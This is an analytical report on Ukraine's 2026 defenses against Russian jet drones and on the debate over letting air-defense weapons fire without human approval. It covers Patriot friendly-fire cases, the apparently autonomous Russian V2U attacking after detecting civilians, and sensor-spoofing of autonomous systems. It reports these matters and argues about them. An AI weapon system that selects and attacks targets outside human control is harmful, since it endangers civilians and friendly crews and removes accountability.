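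According to Katola's *From laser to F-16 cannon* (2026), a third of the jet drones got through in October. Late that month, some air defense units were reporting interception rates of around 80 percent (Euronews, *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress*, 2026). In early December, commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi said that Ukraine as a whole was intercepting at least 80 percent of jet drones (Militarnyi, *From FPV Drones to Ballistic Missiles*, 2026).

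The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The 80 percent reported in October may have come from the best units, and Drapatyi was describing the results of a defense he commands. If both national figures are right, and Russia launched 1,500 jet drones a month as it did in July, the number getting through each month would have fallen from 500 to 300. At the 95 percent interception rate reported for Shaheds in June, 75 would have gotten through.

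Russia was still using the older Geran-2s, and crews that had learned to stop them had to keep doing so while the faster drones passed overhead. By summer Russia was building more than 6,000 one-way attack drones of all kinds each month, and Ukraine counted more than 8,000 drones and missiles destroyed in October.

### Fighters, guns, lasers and satellite links

Fighter jets have the speed that cheap interceptors lack. Defense Express' *Ukrainian F-16s Take Down 40% of russian Jet-Powered Shaheds*, from 8 December, describes the F-16 as one of the most effective weapons against these drones. The 40 percent could be a share of all jet drones launched or only of those shot down. At Drapatyi's interception rate, F-16s account for about half of the interceptions in the first case and stop about a third of the drones launched in the second. Either way, much of Ukraine's defense against jet drones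 depends on crewed aircraft.

Ukraine cannot rely on its Western-supplied fighters to shoot down drones indefinitely. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026) summarizes a study by Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at RUSI, which found that these fighters had destroyed well over 2,500 Gerans and Gerberas, cheaper Russian drones often used as decoys. F-16 pilots use the 20 mm cannon and guided rockets to save missiles. They have to fly close to see such a small target, and fragments from an exploding Geran can hit the aircraft. The flying hours also wear out the airframes faster than Ukraine can sustain. Bronk would save the fighters for cruise missiles and strike missions, and leave as many drones as possible to cheaper weapons, including helicopters and propeller aircraft with machine guns. Those aircraft can catch a Geran-2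 but are poorly suited to intercepting jet-powered drones.

Cheaper weapons against jet drones are only starting to appear. Wild Hornets' new Sting S had shot down its first jet drones by September and was moving toward mass production. In early October, manufacturers told the Associated Press that it could take up to six months to build enough of the new interceptors and train pilots. In December, Militarnyi counted six Ukrainian manufacturers working on defenses against jet drones, two of which had results. Drapatyi was still waiting for an inexpensive weapon that industry could mass-produce. After a number of tests, he thought a cheap surface-to-air missile had potential.

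Guns still have some use against jet drones. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* reported in October that an AI-guided gun turret had shot some down. Automatic aiming could help most with the calculation that Volodymyr found hardest, but a turret must still be near the drone's path and able to reach its altitude. Over 13 days in November, Ukraine showed six ways to bring down jet drones, including a laser and a ground robot, according to Katola. A presidential adviser thought it was too early to discuss mass production of the laser.

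The autumn's progress also depended on Starlink, the satellite internet network run by the American company SpaceX. In October, restrictions on US satellite services disrupted Starlink, and Euronews reported that this threatened the gains against jet drones. SkyFall's remote-control system lets a pilot fly an interceptor from any place with a stable internet connection, so losing the connection can make a working interceptor unusable. More automation would reduce dependence on the connection during the approach, but an operator far from the launch site would still need a link to receive the radar picture, approve the attack and, if necessary, call it off.

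## The dispute over removing human approval

At the end of 2026, every Ukrainian interceptor with a well-documented control sequence still needed a person's approval to attack. Some officers and analysts want defenses against mass drone attacks to fire without it. They expect that people will have too many targets and too little time to approve each shot, and that jamming will cut operators off from their weapons. They also argue that approval under such pressure is a formality.

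### The case for firing without approval

The Cipher Brief commentary that credits Octopus with unapproved intercepts argues that in an attack large enough to overwhelm the defense, waiting for a person to approve every intercept may lead to more deaths than letting a supervised weapon fire in fractions of a second under rules set beforehand. It favors keeping a human in the loop for slow, high-stakes decisions and on the loop for fast, high-volume defense.

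The commentary's evidence that approval can become a formality comes from attack operations. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform, identifies up to 12,000 Russian targets a week from drone and camera feeds, or one every 50 seconds around the clock. People still validate the targets, but the commentary warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" them. It proposes limiting how many priority alerts each person receives and treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning. Approval rates would be a less useful warning in air defense, because an operator would be right to approve every track if they were all Shaheds.

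Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, told a symposium in August 2025 that he wanted systems to identify a threat and automatically select the right weapon against it. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* reports that he also wanted defenses trustworthy enough to fire without involving a human, but he put more weight on adding sensors, intelligence and people. Defense One, not Gainey, supplied the phrase "act first, ask later" in the headline.

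Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at CNA, an American research organization, expects attackers to force the change. He told Mizokami (2024), in *Military AI Drones Could Take Over Future Warfare, Experts Warn*, that once autonomous weapons are cheap enough to use in large numbers, people may find it very difficult to defend against them, and "some key battlefield functions may have to pass to non-human agents." He added that humans would still be essential.

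Losses are another argument for reducing the human role. About a year later, Bendett told Jacobsen in *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War* that minimizing the connection between a machine and its operator was the most viable approach when operators are themselves targets. He expected Russia to turn to higher technology if it could no longer replace its lost soldiers. For Ukraine, The Cipher Brief puts front-line units at 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength and reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. Such losses are a good reason to move operators away from the front and have each one handle more drones, but a weaker reason to remove human approval, since one person at a safe distance can approve many attacks.

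### How well the reasons fit air defense

The number of targets is a problem mainly when they arrive together. If 300 drones come in one night and someone spends 30 seconds checking each, the checks take two and a half hours in total, or 15 minutes for each of ten command posts. But if 30 of the drones cross one sector in five minutes, its command post has ten seconds for each. Approving a whole formation at once would relieve much of that pressure.

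Time is short mostly when approval comes late, and much less so when an operator approves the radar track early, as with MaXon's system.

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) was published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point. In it, Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues that jamming near the front regularly cuts the connection to attack drones, so the operator's part often ends at lock-on, hundreds of meters before impact. An air defense operator who approves an interception before the approach has already made the decision when the link breaks, so jamming only removes the chance to cancel it.

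The charge that approval is a formality is harder to answer. Carey writes that an operator who approves machine-generated targets within seconds is not exercising judgment and is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature." If so, approval adds little safety, but that doesn't mean the software is safe without it.

People also make bad decisions with good information. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was at one location. He authorized fire, which wounded two Rangers. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, with machines helping to catch contradictions, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

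### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

For decades, navies have let defensive weapons fire without a person approving each shot. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US warships, detects and shoots at fast incoming objects on its own once the crew has switched it to automatic mode. It is a last line of defense, and a missile flying at 300 m a second covers the final 2 km in under seven seconds.

Phalanx's task is easier than that of a weapon defending Kyiv. An object speeding straight toward a warship in open water is probably hostile, and rounds that miss usually fall into the sea. A drone over a city may be heading for any of thousands of buildings, so its direction is much weaker evidence of whether it is hostile. Friendly aircraft may also be nearby, and people live below.

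Aegis, the US Navy's larger air defense system, moves the human decision earlier. According to Carey, the ship's commander chooses among "doctrines", sets of rules that combine different levels of autonomy for different threats, and the system carries out the chosen one. Human control did not prevent a disaster in 1988, when the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

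The Patriot air defense system is the closest precedent on land. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew accepted the classification and fired.

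Human approval didn't prevent the Tornado shootdown because the crew that fired relied on the machine's own label. Approval is most useful when the operator has other information, such as a camera picture, a flight plan or a call from the neighboring unit. An operator with only the radar track may repeat the software's mistake. Early approval carries the same risk because, to save time, the operator decides without the camera picture.

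### What can go wrong over a city

The most serious difficulty with removing human approval is the risk of shooting down Ukraine's own aircraft. At CSIS's 2025 event *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, Bendett said that both armies shoot down their own drones when units don't inform each other. Losing a $3,500 interceptor this way is tolerable, but losing a helicopter or an F-16 is not. An autonomous system can't reliably tell friendly aircraft from Geran-2s by speed alone, because the helicopters and light aircraft that hunt the drones fly at similar speeds. Ramos's description of the sky as uncluttered fits high altitudes better than the air over Kyiv during an attack.

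Software that identifies targets correctly in tests may also fail when the enemy changes something. Bendett told Jacobsen that AI-enabled systems don't always adapt quickly, even to minor changes on the battlefield, and that human intuition can often produce a better result. He has similar doubts about swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves. In a 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief, he asked, "If something changes, is the swarm intelligent enough to adapt and then attack?" He had said at the CSIS event that people used the word "swarm" loosely in this war, and that almost every drone in such a group had at least one operator. Both remarks about swarms concern attack drones, but a group of interceptors dividing up targets would also have to adapt to such changes.

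An enemy can cause errors deliberately. Bendett raised the possibility of someone hacking an autonomous system and even turning it against its operators. Burak Oktenli, in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), describes a slower method, in which an adversary distorts sensor data over several weeks so that the system's records look orderly but its information about the world is false. Oktenli also wants detailed logs, but they would not reveal this distortion unless someone checked the data against an outside source.

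Shooting down a decoy hurts nobody, but it uses up an interceptor. Crew commanders currently decide whether a target justifies a launch, so their approval is also a way to ration interceptors. Software could follow a rationing rule, such as holding a fixed number in reserve, but someone would have to revise the rule as Russia changed its mix of drones.

Falling debris is another concern. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that defenders of the American homeland will prefer microwaves and lasers, to avoid explosions and damage from wreckage. Wreckage falls whether or not a person approves the shot, but a person can wait until the drone is over open ground. Early approval makes this harder because the drone keeps flying until the interceptor reaches it. If a person approves a shot at a 500 km/h jet drone 10 km away, and the interceptor flies toward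 it at 300 km/h, the drone travels about 6 km before they meet.

Bendett sees the main ethical problem as letting a system decide what is a target where soldiers and civilians are hard to tell apart, because it is then unclear who is responsible for a wrong strike. Air defense against drones avoids part of this problem because a Shahed has nobody aboard, though people are still at risk if the software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone or if something falls on them. Firing without human approval is therefore easier to justify here than in ground attack, but only if the weapon reliably fires only at the class of targets it is meant for.

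### Carey's limits by weapon, area and time

Carey wants commanders to make their decisions before combat begins, when they have time to think. They would first choose a weapon's program, which sets the classes of target it may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may do by itself. Each weapon would also carry a certified rating for how reliably it can execute that program.

Commanders would then divide the map into cells, classify the risk in each, and set a maximum level of autonomy for a limited time. A weapon with a high enough rating could attack without human approval in a cell with no civilians or friendly forces. A lower-rated weapon near a hospital would need direct human control. Each weapon would store these limits and track its position and the time without a live link. When it left the cell or the period expired, it would switch to its most restrictive mode.

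Carey wrote mainly about attack drones, but the same approach could apply to air defense. A commander might close a block of airspace over farmland to friendly aircraft from 1 to 3 a.m. and let interceptors attack any propeller-driven Geran inside it. Over the nearby city, the interceptors would still need human approval for each target. This would deal with much of the danger to aircraft and from debris, and an investigator could later check who had opened the block to interceptors and on what information.

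It would work less well where friendly aircraft have to fly among the targets, as they often do during a large attack. Navigation errors also grow when a weapon has no outside signal, and Carey would not certify a weapon for autonomous use in a cell where the possible error was too large. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome machine-drafted maps, with people keeping the final decision. That decision could also become a formality, because a tired officer could approve a map as carelessly as a target, and with wider consequences. But maps change more slowly than targets, so the officer would at least have time to examine them.

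### The V2U and the software above the weapon

Kateryna Bondar had found in a study a year earlier that people still decided whether to attack. In April 2026, she reported an apparent exception in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concluding that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and was still developing it despite civilian casualties. The V2U carries a warhead of up to 3 kg and has an estimated range of 40 to 60 km.

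V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network. Those from October and November had no communication equipment, so nobody could have approved an attack after launch. The drones carried an Nvidia computing module, reportedly running image-recognition software that can pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. Bondar also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked.

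The missing modem and the software together make it likely that the V2U selects targets independently. The missing modem alone would prove little, since early Shaheds also flew without a link, to a point programmed before launch. The May attack is weaker evidence because V2Us still carried modems at the time, so an operator may have intervened. Bendett told Jacobsen that Russia doesn't publicly acknowledge the drone and that most of what is known about it comes from Ukrainian sources.

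Bondar's next paper seems to contradict this finding. In June, she and Matt Mande wrote in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest. Yet in the same paper they call the V2U fully autonomous and later state that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

The two papers conflict partly because they use different standards. The June paper describes a machine that receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route, its target and how to strike. A V2U could fall short of that and still choose and attack a target on its own. The papers' wording remains inconsistent, but both fit the narrower conclusion that Russia has probably used a drone that selects its own targets.

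Bondar and Mande are more concerned with the software that directs many weapons at once. They want the Pentagon to define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Under this definition, a program that matched radar tracks to interceptors and launched them by itself would count as an autonomous weapon, even if each interceptor only flew to its assigned target. Regulators who examined only the interceptors would miss the program's decision about what to attack.

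Bondar and Mande's proposal would also cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", wording loose enough that it could include software that only advises a person. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions. The difference between the two positions may be small, since Bondar and Mande keep the Pentagon's basic test and extend what it applies to.

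A focus on software also addresses the worry that defensive systems will end up in attack drones. At the CSIS event in 2025, Bondar described AI modules that developers can attach to almost any drone, each made up of a chip and sometimes a camera. A module that steers an interceptor into a Shahed would need new training data to find trucks or soldiers, but much of the guidance could stay the same. The argument for firing without human approval, that nobody is aboard the target, would then no longer hold.

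### American policy and the UN talks

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy, a point CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made about the earlier version. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding.

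Supervised defense against saturation attacks is exempt from this senior review. The exemption covers weapons that select and engage objects, not people, to protect staffed installations and crewed vehicles and ships. An operator must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The weapon may be located away from the installation it protects, which an older Department of Defense text did not say explicitly. Testing and legal review are still required.

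An interceptor guarding a staffed power station would probably qualify. Whether a whole city counts as an installation is less clear. An interceptor exempted from the review would need one if the military modified it to attack ground targets by itself, so the directive already partly controls reuse.

The directive also limits how much one approval can cover. A single approval can cover a particular flight of aircraft, for example, but not every aircraft of one model. A human therefore stays in the loop when approving an attack on twelve Gerans on a radar screen, but not when ordering interceptors to attack any Geran that appears in the next hour. Approving a specific group of drones may be enough to defend against many mass attacks.

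These rules bind American forces, not Ukraine's, and they may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision since.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgment (Gallego, 2026). According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned of friendly fire and civilian harm, and of adversaries who might deliberately trigger such incidents so that host countries would restrict American bases. The Pentagon had already resisted limits on autonomy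 in February and March, when it took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

International rules are further off. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade, and in 2019 they agreed on the principle that humans must remain responsible for their use. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, lists the United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom among the countries that consistently resisted negotiating a binding agreement. A UN group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had until the treaty's 2026 review conference to formulate elements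 of an instrument, but its mandate left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.
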